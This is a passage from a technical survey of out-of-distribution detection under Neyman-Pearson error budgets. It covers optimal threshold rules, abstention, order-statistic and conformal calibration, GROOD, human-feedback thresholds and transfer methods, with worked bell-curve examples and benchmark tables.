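| Softmax baseline | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| SIRC | 0.291 | 0.327 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| Plug-in rule, ID data only | 0.235 | 0.254 |
| Plug-in rule, wild data | 0.212 | 0.255 |

SIRC, a heuristic from 2022, multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. SIRC and the ID-only rule in the table both use the size of the network's features as the outlier score. The wild data contained 10% outliers of the same kind as the test in the first column, and 90% random web images in the second. Wild data helped when the test outliers were of a kind already in it, but not on average when they were new. On house numbers, the rule without wild data was clearly better in the second setting, at 0.223 compared with 0.289.

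The ID-only rule's performance depends heavily on the outlier score. With ImageNet as ID data, the version in the table did worse than the softmax baseline on all eight outlier collections. A version with a different score had the best result on five of them (on photographs of celebrities, for example, 0.145 compared with 0.241 for the baseline) but did worse than the baseline on the other three. Without examples of outliers, an operator cannot tell in advance which score will work. Like AUROC, the areas average over all rejection rates instead of measuring performance at a fixed budget.

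### When a threshold rule is optimal

The proofs above cover one objective at a time. Průša and Franc (2024), in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, treat them together. They take any three non-negative functions R, p and q with finite integrals and consider the problem

minimise ∫ R(x)c(x)dx, subject to ∫ p(x)c(x)dx ≥ δ and ∫ q(x)c(x)dx ≤ σ.

The theorem shows that for every optimal rule there are numbers μ and λ such that the rule accepts almost all inputs with R(x)/p(x) + μq(x)/p(x) below λ and rejects almost all inputs with a value above λ. The functions need not be continuous, and the inputs can be discrete or continuous. The theorem does not determine the acceptance probability for inputs with a value of exactly λ, which may differ from input to input.

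In the proof, each input is a point in the plane, with q/p on one axis and R/p on the other. If no straight line separated the accepted points from the rejected ones, the operator could shift some acceptance probability between two or three points and improve the objective without breaking a limit. In the four-group example, a line with a slope of −0.1 separates the clear and unusual groups from the other two.

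Many known problems reduce to this form. One is to accept as many ID inputs as possible while keeping the error on them below a limit. Tadeusz Pietraszek posed it in 2005, and according to Průša and Franc, the optimal rule was found 14 years later. Another problem sets a minimum precision, the share of accepted inputs that are ID, instead of a ceiling on the share of outliers accepted. In the simulation by Franc and colleagues, where a quarter of inputs are outliers, a precision of 90% at an ID acceptance of 70% corresponds to a ceiling of 23.3%. This is slightly looser than the 20% used before, so the error falls from 13.3% to 12.9%.

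Some operators need a separate limit for each kind of outlier. A hospital might accept up to 20% of badly exposed scans but only 1% of scans that show an unknown disease. The short proof for the bounded model extends to this case. A rule is optimal if it thresholds the sum of e(x) and a weighted likelihood ratio for each kind of outlier, and meets all the limits exactly. Průša and Franc leave open whether their full theorem also extends to several limits. With finitely many possible inputs, the problem is still a linear program that standard software can solve.

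### Correct predictions against wrong ones

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, return to a single likelihood ratio, this time comparing inputs the classifier labels correctly with those it labels wrongly, whatever the reason. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score is the density of correctly labelled inputs divided by the density of wrongly labelled ones.

The softmax baseline is therefore optimal if the largest class probability equals the true chance of a correct label, because it then ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. Because real networks are often overconfident, Heng and Soh also estimate the ratio from distances. One of their scores measures how much closer an input lies to training images the classifier labelled correctly than to those it labelled wrongly.

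The experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet and six variants with covariate shifts such as sketches and corruptions. Averaged over all acceptance rates and the seven datasets, the error on accepted inputs was 8.4% with the softmax baseline and 9.8% with distances to all training images. Treating correctly and wrongly classified training images separately reduced the distance score's error to 5.9%. The gap between the two largest class outputs, an existing score, had an error of 5.7% alone and 5.0% combined with the new distance score. On product reviews, the best combination reduced the error only from 13.9% with the softmax baseline to 13.6%.

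Pooling all mistakes is convenient under covariate shift, where every input has a correct label. With outliers, it fixes the trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. If a share π of inputs are outliers and each of them counts as a wrong prediction, the chance of a correct label at x is

(1 − e(x)) / (1 + L(x)·π/(1 − π)).

The outlier share now determines the weight on L, and the operator has no separate setting to enforce a ceiling. In the four-group example with an ID floor of 80%, this score accepts the clear and unusual groups when π is 0.1, which lets in 35% of outliers. When π is 0.01, it accepts the look-alike group instead, which lets in 70% of outliers. This minimises the total number of mistakes because outliers are rare, but it exceeds the ceiling.

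### Leaving some cases undecided

If the two error limits conflict, the operator can relax one of them or let the system leave some inputs undecided, for example for a person to examine. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) studies the second option for two classes, which here can be ID inputs and outliers. The system should leave as few inputs undecided as possible while keeping both errors below their limits. Each error is calculated only over decided inputs, so the ID error is the share of decided ID inputs that the system wrongly rejects.

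The best rule uses two thresholds on the likelihood ratio and leaves the inputs between them undecided. One of Rava and Gang's simulations is equivalent to the two bell curves used throughout. If the system must decide every case, it accepts 24% of outliers with a 10% budget. With limits of 10% on both errors, the rule accepts inputs below 0.6, rejects those above 1.4 and leaves 19.4% undecided. Lowering both limits to 5% would leave about 43% undecided.

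An undecided ID input still gets no automatic label. In the 10% case, the system accepts 73% of ID inputs, rejects 8% and leaves 19% undecided. If nobody can examine the undecided inputs, the system in effect refuses 27% of ID inputs.

In practice, the thresholds have to be chosen from data. Rava and Gang count decisions and errors for every pair of thresholds on a labelled sample not used to train the score. A pair passes if the counts are strong enough evidence that both true errors are below their limits. For example, with limits of 10% and an overall failure probability of 5%, a pair that makes no errors needs at most 51 decisions in each class to pass. A single random process bounds the chance that any pair exceeding a limit passes, so the test doesn't have to get stricter as the number of pairs grows. The procedure then combines the passing pairs into the rule that decides the most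 cases. That rule meets both limits with probability at least 95%, however poor the score is.

This guarantee leaves more cases undecided. For the bell curves, with 500 training and 500 calibration examples per class, the procedure left 42.2% undecided on average, more than twice the minimum. It was also more cautious than required, breaking a limit in at most 0.5% of repetitions in this set of simulations, although 5% was allowed. An earlier method that only required the measured errors to be below the limits left fewer cases undecided, but broke at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of repetitions. On the COMPAS reoffending data, limits of 30% left 35.5% of people unclassified, limits of 25% left 64.0%, and limits of 20% left 95.8%.

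For OOD detection, the calibration sample would have to include labelled outliers, which an operator with only wild data does not have. The guarantee still holds if the share of outliers changes, because it treats the two classes separately, but it no longer holds if the kind of outlier changes.

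## Setting the threshold so that the budget holds on new data

Rava and Gang's procedure needs labelled outliers because it limits both errors. An operator who limits only false rejections can choose the threshold from ID data alone. They compute any trained score, whether from WOODS, SAL or an ordinary classifier, on ID inputs held out from training, then set the threshold so that few enough of these calibration inputs score above it. This works with or without constraints during training and for any share of outliers. The difficulty is deciding how many calibration inputs the detector may reject.

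### Why rejecting 5% of the sample breaks the budget half the time

Suppose that higher scores are more suspicious and that the operator has 1,000 calibration inputs. The obvious threshold for a 5% budget leaves exactly 50 of them above it. Let t\* be the threshold that would reject exactly 5% of all ID inputs. On average, 50 calibration inputs lie above t\*, with a standard deviation of about 7 across samples. If only 45 lie above t\*, the operator has to set the threshold below t\* to reject 50, and the detector then rejects more than 5% of new ID inputs. The obvious threshold breaks the budget whenever 50 or fewer calibration inputs lie above t\*, which happens in 54% of samples.

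Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, drew 1,000 data sets from the same two bell curves used throughout this text. Each data set had 1,000 inputs, about half of them ID. When they set the obvious threshold on each data set, only about half of the thresholds kept to the 5% budget, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

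This matters more when the calibration sample is small. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the true false-rejection rate lies between about 4.0% and 6.3% in nine samples out of ten, which many operators could accept. With 100 inputs, the range is 2.6% to 10.2%.

### The order-statistic rule

Tong and colleagues choose a stricter threshold, so that the budget fails with a probability of at most δ. They sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and reject new inputs that score above the k-th. The true false-rejection rate exceeds α only if at least k calibration scores lie below t\*. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the binomial distribution gives

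P(false-rejection rate > α) ≤ Σ (n choose j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

The rule picks the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ. With n = 1,000 and both α and δ at 5%, k is 962, so the detector may reject 38 calibration inputs instead of 50.

The strictest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest calibration score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ⁿ, the probability that no calibration input lies above t\*. A 5% budget with 95% confidence requires at least 59 inputs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485 while 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051. A 10% budget with the same confidence requires 29 inputs, and a 5% budget with 90% confidence requires 45. Tong and colleagues mistakenly swap these last two figures. A 1% budget with 95% confidence requires 299.

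The table shows how much this caution raises the share of outliers accepted for the two bell curves, where a detector with the exact threshold for a 5% budget accepts 36% of outliers. The last two columns give the median over calibration samples.

| Calibration inputs | Rejections allowed | True false-rejection rate | Outlier-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 61% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7% | 55% |
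| 500 | 16 | 3.3% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 37% |

With the minimum sample, the detector therefore stays within the budget but accepts 25 percentage points more outliers than necessary. With 1,000 inputs, this excess falls to about five points. ID data are usually plentiful, so an operator can often use a sample of this size.

The rule assumes that the calibration inputs are independent of each other and of the training data, and that future ID inputs follow the same distribution. It assumes nothing about the outliers or the quality of the score. Even with a useless score, the rule stays within the budget, although it catches hardly any outliers. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the amount of training data affects the score and hence the type II error, but not the guarantee on the type I error. If several inputs can share the same score,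 the guarantee still holds, but the rule may be more conservative than necessary.

A calibration sample is no longer independent of the network if the operator also uses it to choose among several networks. Suppose the operator calibrates ten networks on the same sample, each with 95% confidence, and keeps the one that accepts the least wild data. Each threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, so the chance for the chosen network could be as high as 50%. Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose choosing the network and the threshold on the same held-out data, which has this weakness. The operator can recalibrate the chosen network on a new sample, or set δ to 0.5% for each of the ten. With 1,000 inputs, the second option reduces the number of allowed rejections from 38 to 32.

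The rule is harder to use when the protected class is rare. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where they wanted to limit the rate of missed killings. Only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a killing. Half of those went into training, which left 30 for calibration, too few to guarantee with 90% confidence that any budget below 7.4% would hold.

The method has changed little since. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, apply the same rule to multi-dimensional arrays. Their default is a 10% budget with 90% confidence, which requires at least 22 calibration inputs.

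### A guarantee on average: conformal p-values

Conformal methods also use held-out ID scores, but they usually guarantee the budget only on average over calibration samples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study tests that give each new input x the p-value

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as suspicious as x) / (n + 1).

The detector rejects x when u(x) ≤ α. If x is ID, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the probability of rejecting it is at most α. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% budget, 49 calibration inputs score above the threshold, only one fewer than the 50 that make up 5% of the set.

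| Rule | Calibration inputs above the threshold | Average false-rejection rate | Samples that break the 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious threshold | 50 | 5.09% | 54% |
| Conformal | 49 | 5.00% | 48% |
| Order statistic, 95% confidence | 38 | 3.90% | 4% |

The conformal rule suits an operator who recalibrates every week with fresh data, because the good and bad weeks average out. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the detector for a year relies on a single calibration sample, and if that sample is unlucky, the detector exceeds the budget all year.

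Bates and colleagues therefore also construct p-values that hold for the particular sample the operator has. They raise each p-value enough that, with probability 1 − δ, the false-rejection rate stays within the budget at every α simultaneously. The operator can then look at the scores before choosing the budget, which the order-statistic rule doesn't allow because it covers only one α, fixed in advance.

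This freedom makes the detector more conservative about flagging inputs as outliers. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. If the operator had committed to that single threshold, raising the p-value to about 0.0315 would be enough.

### Testing many inputs together

Many rejections can be wrong even when the budget holds. In the bell-curve example, if the budget is 5% and 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, 41% of rejections are wrong. If a person has to investigate each rejection, the operator may prefer to limit this percentage. Its expected value is the false discovery rate.

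The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and rejects the r inputs with the smallest p-values. With a target of α = 10% and large samples, it would reject about 20 ID inputs and 197 outliers in the example. Only 9% of these rejections would be wrong, but the detector would accept 80% of outliers. This target is equivalent to an error budget of about 0.2% here, and to a smaller one when outliers are rarer.

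The p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration sample. If that sample contains few suspicious inputs, every new input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two ID inputs is only 1/(n + 2). They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below its target, on average over calibration samples.

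Other tests fail, including Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. Each pair of p-values is only slightly correlated, but a large batch has many pairs. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration sample, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration samples, the rate is above 71%. Bates and colleagues give a corrected version that brings the average back to 5%.

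They also compared ordinary and adjusted p-values on seven standard data sets, using a detector trained on ID data alone. One in ten test inputs was an outlier, the false discovery target was 20%, and the adjusted p-values had 90% confidence. The table covers four of the data sets, and its two middle columns show the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across calibration samples.

| Data set | False discoveries, ordinary | False discoveries, adjusted | Outliers caught, ordinary | Outliers caught, adjusted |
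|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |

When outliers are easy to recognise, the stronger guarantee catches almost as many as the ordinary p-values do, but on the digits data it misses more than three quarters of the outliers they would catch. Bates and colleagues leave it to practitioners to decide whether the guarantee is worth the loss.

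A small calibration sample also limits how many inputs an operator can test together, because with n calibration inputs no conformal p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration inputs, 100,000 new inputs and a false discovery target of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure must reject at least about 1,000 inputs or none at all. If only a few dozen of the new inputs were outliers, it would miss them, however extreme their scores.

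### GROOD: the same budget for every class

A budget for all ID inputs together can also hide large differences between classes. With ten equally common classes, a detector that rejects half of all birds and nothing else meets a 5% budget. Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, show that a single threshold on the class outputs rejects the ten CIFAR-10 classes at different rates. Their method, GROOD, gives each class its own Neyman-Pearson problem with the same budget, in five steps:

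1. The image part of CLIP turns each image into 768 features. GROOD leaves this network unchanged.
2. Each class gets two scores: the output of a linear classifier trained on the features, and a similarity that rises as an image's features approach the class average.
3. GROOD fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to the scores of the ID images in that class.
4. A second, much wider normal distribution centred on zero represents outliers, on the assumption that they score low on both measures.
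5. For each class, GROOD sets a cut-off on the ratio of the two densities so that the fitted ID distribution loses exactly the budgeted share.

The method needs no outliers, real or unlabelled. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, its rule is the best possible if both normal distributions are correct. However, Vojíř and colleagues chose the outlier distribution by hand. If real outliers score differently, the detector may accept more of them than necessary, though this doesn't affect whether it stays within the budget.

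The budget depends only on the ID distribution. Vojíř and colleagues found that the normal distribution fits reasonably well across many tasks, and they expect it to fail when a class consists of several clusters. But a 5% budget depends on the tails of the distribution, where a small misfit can change the error rate considerably. GROOD also has no margin for sampling error, and some classes have 100 images or fewer. Even if the scores were perfectly normal, about half of the classes could be expected to exceed the budget, just as the obvious threshold does in half of all samples.

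The benchmark results don't show how well the budget held. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, GROOD had an FPR95 of 0.00% on house numbers, 0.09% on textures, 1.05% on places and 13.41% on CIFAR-100 images. These results are excellent, but FPR95 is measured at a new threshold set on the test data, and the main paper never compares the budget with the share of new ID images rejected. Much of GROOD's success also comes from CLIP. On tasks where both the classes and the style of the images differ, the similarity score alone had an average FPR95 of 8.62% with CLIP features and 69.34% with features from a network trained on ImageNet. On a test with aircraft variants, where CLIP's features are less useful, GROOD's AUROC was 54.18%, close to chance.

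An operator could combine GROOD's density ratio with the order-statistic rule and calibrate each class separately. Keeping a 5% budget with 95% confidence in a single class takes at least 59 held-out images. For all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to keep that budget at once with the same confidence, δ has to be 0.05% for each class, which raises the minimum to 149 images per class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so calibration would use nearly a third of them.

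### Limiting accepted outliers with human labels

A threshold that keeps false rejections at 5% may still accept most outliers. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, cite outlier-acceptance rates of 60% to 96% at this threshold on the OpenOOD benchmark. For medical scans they consider an accepted outlier worse than a false rejection, because a rejected scan simply goes to a doctor. They therefore reverse the problem:

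maximise the share of ID inputs accepted, subject to outlier-acceptance rate ≤ α.

They call this controlling the false positive rate. Bates and colleagues use the same words for limiting false rejections.

For the two bell curves, a 5% limit on accepted outliers requires a threshold of 0.355, at which the detector rejects 36% of ID inputs. The operator can't compute this threshold in advance without knowing the outliers, so Vishwakarma and colleagues learn it during deployment:

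1. At first, a human expert labels every input.
2. The system uses the outliers found so far to estimate, for each possible threshold, the share of outliers it would accept.
3. It adds a margin for sampling error and picks the most permissive threshold at which the total is at most α.
4. From then on, the expert labels every rejected input and a random fraction p of the accepted ones, and the system keeps updating the threshold.

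The random checks are necessary because without them the expert would never see an accepted outlier. With p = 0.2, the expert finds only one in five accepted outliers, so each one found counts five times in the estimate.

The system updates the threshold after every input, and any update could be wrong, so the margin has to hold for all thresholds and all times at once. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, once the expert has found enough outliers, the outlier-acceptance rate stays within the limit from then on with probability at least 1 − δ.

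This proven margin is too wide for practical use. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, δ = 0.2 and a 5% limit, the expert would have to find about 16,600 outliers before the system could accept anything. In their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues used a narrower margin of the same form and chose its constants by simulating coin tosses. This margin kept accepted outliers below 5% in tests with simulated scores and with CIFAR-10, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

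Even with the narrower margin, the outlier-acceptance rate takes time to approach its limit when outliers are rare. The table gives averages over ten runs with simulated scores and a 5% limit. The last column shows when the rate came within one percentage point of the limit. By then, the system was no longer rejecting many more inputs than necessary.

| Outlier share π | Inputs before the system accepts any | Inputs until within one point of the limit |
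|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

In every row, the system starts accepting inputs after the expert has found about 354 outliers. The times in the last column vary widely between runs, and at π = 20% their standard deviation is nearly as large as their average.

The expert has to keep labelling inputs even at the best threshold. In the simulation with 20% outliers, this threshold rejects 11% of ID inputs and 95% of outliers, so the expert labels 28% of all inputs. Checking a fifth of the accepted inputs brings the total to 42%. A smaller p would reduce the number of checks but widen the margin. This much labelling may be acceptable in a hospital where doctors already read every scan, but hardly in a service that handles millions of images a day.

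The guarantee still holds if the ID data or the proportion of outliers changes, because neither affects the share of outliers that a given threshold accepts. It fails if new kinds of outlier appear, because the old labelled outliers no longer represent the current ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest using only the most recent labelled outliers, and returning to full human review when the estimated acceptance rate is clearly above the limit. Full review immediately stops outliers from being accepted, but the expert has to find about 354 new ones before the system can accept anything again. If outliers make up 1% of inputs, the expert has to label about 35,000 inputs to find that many.

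## When the normal data or the outliers change: transfer methods, 2025 and 2026

A threshold calibrated on held-out ID inputs stays within its error budget only while new ID inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration sample. In the bell-curve example, ID inputs follow N(0,1) and a threshold of 1.645 rejects 5% of them. If a new camera shifts their mean to 0.5, the same threshold rejects 12.6%. A larger calibration sample would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the old distribution more precise.

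A change in the outliers has a different effect. It leaves the budget intact but can ruin detection.

| Change, with the threshold still at 1.645 | False-rejection rate | Outlier-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| ID mean moves from 0 to 0.5 | 12.6% | 36% |
| ID mean moves from 0 to −0.5 | 1.6% | 36% |
| Outlier mean moves from 2 to 1 | 5% | 74% |

With the new camera, the operator has to raise the threshold to 2.145 to bring the in-distribution error back to the 5% budget, and the detector then accepts 56% of outliers.

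An operator may not be able to tell from wild data alone which change has occurred. If 10% of wild inputs are outliers, the detector rejects 10.9% of wild data with the old camera and 17.7% with the new one. It would also reject 17.7% with the old camera if the outlier share rose to 22%. The operator therefore needs either labelled inputs from the new conditions or an assumption about what can change. Researchers call the old conditions the source and the new ones the target.

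### What a small sample of outliers can teach

When the outliers change, few new ones are available for retraining at first. Under Kalan and Kpotufe's worst-case limit, halving the excess in accepted outliers usually takes four times as many training outliers. The limit holds even if the learner knows the ID distribution exactly, so extra ID data cannot replace the missing outliers. It applies whenever the candidate set contains two detectors that accept some input in common but each reject an input the other accepts.

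Every candidate set with a VC dimension of at least 3 meets this condition, including linear detectors on two features and practically any neural network. Thresholds on a single score do not meet it. If the ID distribution is known and continuous, the threshold that uses the full error budget rejects everything that any other threshold within the budget rejects, so the learner can choose it without seeing any outliers. The learner therefore needs outliers mostly to learn the score.

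### Borrowing outliers from a related source

*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) supplements a few target outliers with many source outliers. For example, a forecaster who wants to detect heavy rain in one region may have plenty of records from another. The source and target problems have the same ID distribution and differ only in their outliers. All the examples are labelled, unlike the wild data in WOODS.

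*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (2023) had developed the theory for error counts, but without a practical algorithm. It showed that a source can be useful here even if it looks unrelated in ordinary classification. Suppose that ID inputs follow N(0,1), target outliers N(2,1) and source outliers N(4,1). If ID inputs and outliers are equally common, the threshold that minimizes total error is 1 for the target and 2 for the source. With a 5% budget for ID errors, the best threshold is 1.645 for both.

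The newer method replaces error counts with a surrogate loss φ, a nondecreasing function that equals 1 at zero. A detector gives each input x a score h(x) and rejects it if the score is zero or more. An ID input has the rejection loss φ(h(x)), and an outlier has the acceptance loss φ(−h(x)). As with the hinge loss in WOODS-alt, the mean rejection loss is an upper bound on the false-rejection rate.

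With m ID inputs, n_T target outliers and n_S source outliers, the method first finds the lowest mean acceptance loss on the target outliers that any detector within the budget can reach. It then solves

minimise mean acceptance loss on source outliers,

subject to mean acceptance loss on target outliers ≤ that lowest value + 2K/√n_T,

and mean rejection loss on ID inputs ≤ α + K/(2√m).

The first constraint keeps every detector that does not perform clearly worse than the best one on the small target sample, and the method then uses the source outliers to choose among them. If the source outliers lay around −2 instead of 4, the best detector for them would reject inputs below −1.645 and accept nearly every target outlier. Even a modest target sample would rule out that detector.

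The constant K equals 8BL + 2M√(2 log(2/δ)), where B measures the complexity of the candidate set, L the steepness of the loss and M its largest value. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the chosen detector satisfies

- mean rejection loss on ID inputs ≤ α + K/√m,
- excess acceptance loss on target outliers ≤ the smaller of 4K/√n_T and c(K/√n_S)^(1/ρ) + 4Δ.

Δ is how much more loss the best source detector has on target outliers than the best target detector at a budget of α + K/√m. The transfer exponent ρ and the constant c describe how a detector's excess loss on source outliers translates into excess loss on target outliers. If K and c were 1 and there were 2,500 source outliers, the term with ρ would be 0.02 for ρ = 1 but 0.14 for ρ = 2. In the example with source outliers around 4, ρ is 1 and c is about 15 for error counts. Those source outliers are so easy to catch that a slightly higher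 threshold misses only a few more of them but many more target outliers.

An uninformative source makes ρ or Δ large, but the limit of 4K/√n_T still applies because it comes from the target constraint. The method therefore limits the harm from irrelevant source data, though Kalan and colleagues describe it as avoiding this harm, which is called negative transfer. A bad source can still make the detector somewhat worse, because the same argument applied to target data alone gives a smaller limit of K/√n_T.

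These limits are of little use for small samples. With δ = 0.05, K is at least 5.4 times the largest possible loss, even if the complexity B is zero. With 50 target outliers, the limit on the excess is then about three times the largest possible loss. With 4,000 ID inputs and a 5% budget, the guaranteed false-rejection rate is no better than 13.6%.

### Results on rain and credit data

The practical version, TLNP, trains a network on a weighted sum of the three losses. For each of twelve weights on the source loss, from 0 to 100, it adjusts the weight on the ID loss until the network rejects close to the budgeted share of ID training inputs. It then keeps the networks whose outlier-acceptance rate on the target sample is within 0.5/√n_T of the lowest (about seven percentage points for 50 target outliers). From these, it picks the network that accepts the fewest source outliers.

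Kalan and colleagues tested TLNP on five problems, with 50 target outliers, 2,500 source outliers and about 4,000 ID inputs. Two problems use ClimSim, a climate data set with 124 features, with heavy rain as the outlier and neighbouring regions as the source. The third uses NASA weather records with six features, from locations in the US and Africa. The fourth uses credit data, and its outliers are people who fall seriously behind on repayments. The target group is aged 36 or under, and the source group is older. In the fifth, the target and source outliers follow the same 15-dimensional normal distribution. The budget is 10% for credit and 5% for the others. The table gives outlier-acceptance rates averaged over ten runs.

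| Method | ClimSim, first region | ClimSim, second region | NASA | Credit | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target outliers only | 29% | 26% | 40% | 83% | 60% |
| Source outliers only | 40% | 22% | 70% | 83% | 42% |
| Both, pooled | 39% | 22% | 72% | 84% | 42% |
| TLNP | 26% | 18% | 37% | 57% | 45% |

TLNP accepts the smallest share of outliers on four problems and nearly matches the best method on the fifth, where the source outliers are perfect substitutes for target outliers. On the NASA data, pooling the two samples nearly doubles the share of outliers accepted, while TLNP does no worse than training on the target alone. Its three-point advantages on the NASA data and in the first ClimSim region are no larger than the spread between runs. Its improvement on the credit data is the most striking, because neither sample alone gives a detector much better than random rejection, which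 would accept 90% of outliers at this budget. That improvement presumably comes from giving the source an intermediate weight.

The comparison does not show whether the detectors stay within their error budgets on new data. TLNP measures false rejections on its training inputs, so an operator would still need to calibrate the final threshold on a separate ID sample.

### When both distributions shift

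TLNP assumes that ID inputs are the same in source and target, so it cannot bring the false-rejection rate back within budget after the camera changes. *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) drops this assumption. It uses ID inputs and outliers from both source and target, with sample sizes m_S, m_T, n_S and n_T. A detector within the budget on source data may exceed it on target data, and a small target sample gives only a rough estimate of the false-rejection rate.

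The procedure narrows the set of candidate detectors in three steps:

1. It keeps detectors whose mean rejection loss on target ID inputs is at most α + K/√m_T, and whose acceptance loss on target outliers is within 6K/√n_T of the best detector under the stricter budget α − K/√m_T.
2. It finds the smallest source budget s, starting from α, at which at least one of these detectors has a rejection loss of at most s + K/√m_S on source ID inputs. It discards the detectors that exceed this level.
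3. Among the rest, it looks for a detector that is within 2K/√n_S of the lowest acceptance loss on source outliers and within 2K/√n_T of the lowest on target outliers. If there is none, it ignores the source outliers and takes the detector with the lowest loss on target outliers.

The guarantee again limits both errors. Let F(u) be the highest rejection loss on target ID inputs among detectors whose rejection loss on source ID inputs is at most u. With probability at least 1 − 4δ,

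- rejection loss on target ID inputs ≤ the smaller of α + 2K/√m_T and F(s + 2K/√m_S),
- excess acceptance loss on target outliers ≤ c times the smaller of K/√n_T and D + G(4K/√n_S).

D and G refer to the detector with the lowest loss on source outliers among those within the budget on both source and target. D is this detector's excess loss on target outliers. G(u) is the most by which another detector's loss on target outliers can exceed this detector's if its loss on source outliers is at most u higher. If the source and target share an ID distribution, s equals α and F(u) equals u, so the result reduces to the earlier one.

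The bell curves illustrate a case where source ID data can keep a detector within its budget. Suppose source ID inputs follow N(0,1), target ID inputs follow N(−0.5,1), and the detectors are thresholds judged by error counts. If the detector may reject 5% of target ID inputs, the best threshold is 1.145, which rejects 12.6% of source ID inputs. With enough outliers and source data, the second step sets s near 12.6% and discards lower thresholds. The remaining thresholds reject at most about 5% of target ID inputs, even if the target ID sample is too small to establish this.

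With the new camera, the shift is in the other direction and source data help much less. The best target threshold, 2.145, rejects only 1.6% of source ID inputs, but the search for s starts at 5%. A threshold of 1.645 passes the source test but rejects 12.6% of target ID inputs. The best rate that source data can guarantee is therefore 12.6%, and reducing it to 5% requires target ID data.

The operator can run the procedure without knowing F, G or D, and the data determine s. But without F, G and D, the operator cannot calculate how much the source improves the guarantee. The margins also depend on K, which requires a bound on the complexity of the candidate set. In practice, the engineer has to choose the margins.

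Kalan and colleagues tested the method on heavy rain with a 10% budget. They used 40 ID inputs and 40 outliers from the target, and between 50 and 950 of each from the source. Compared with training on target data alone, the method kept false rejections closer to the budget and accepted fewer outliers when the source was informative, and performed about as well when it was uninformative. The theorem does not cover these experiments because it requires K/√m_T to be at most 7α/16. With a 10% budget and δ = 0.05, that takes more than 15,000 target ID inputs.

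The comparison omits a simpler alternative: training the detector on source data, then using 29 of the 40 target ID inputs to set a threshold that keeps false rejections within the 10% budget with 95% confidence. This detector might accept many outliers, but 29 inputs would be enough for the false-rejection guarantee to hold.

### Finding a new category when the known ones have shifted

Transfer methods need labelled outliers, but Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, consider an operator who has only source ID data and unlabelled target data, in which the known categories have shifted and a new one has appeared. Their motivating case is a Michigan hospital whose sepsis-prediction tool began raising too many alarms at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Patients with a new disease had arrived, and the mix of other patients had also changed because at first only urgent cases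 came in.

Blanchard and colleagues' method ranks inputs by how much more common they are in wild data than in in-distribution data. A change in the mix of known patients can distort this ranking.

| Group | Share of source data | Share of target data |
|---|---|---|
| Planned admissions | 90% | 40% |
| Urgent admissions | 10% | 50% |
| New disease | 0% | 10% |

Suppose each available detector can reject exactly one group. A classifier trained to tell source from target data, with equal weight on both, would reject urgent admissions because they make up 50% of the target data but only 10% of the source data. That exceeds a 5% budget on source data, and the best remaining detector rejects the new disease. Wald and Saria's method, CoNoC, likewise rejects as many target inputs as possible while limiting rejections on source data.

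A more flexible detector could use up the same budget by rejecting half of the urgent admissions along with the new disease. It would then reject 5% of source inputs but 28% of the known patients in the target data. The budget therefore has to be close to the false-rejection rate of an ideal detector for the new category, which is zero here. Wald and Saria leave the budget for the user to set.

Like SCONE, the method needs an assumption about the shift, because swapping the shifted known categories with the new one can leave the unlabelled data unchanged. If the two are equally common and neither appears in the source data, a detector's error rates before and after the swap add up to 100%, so it does no better than chance in one of the two cases.

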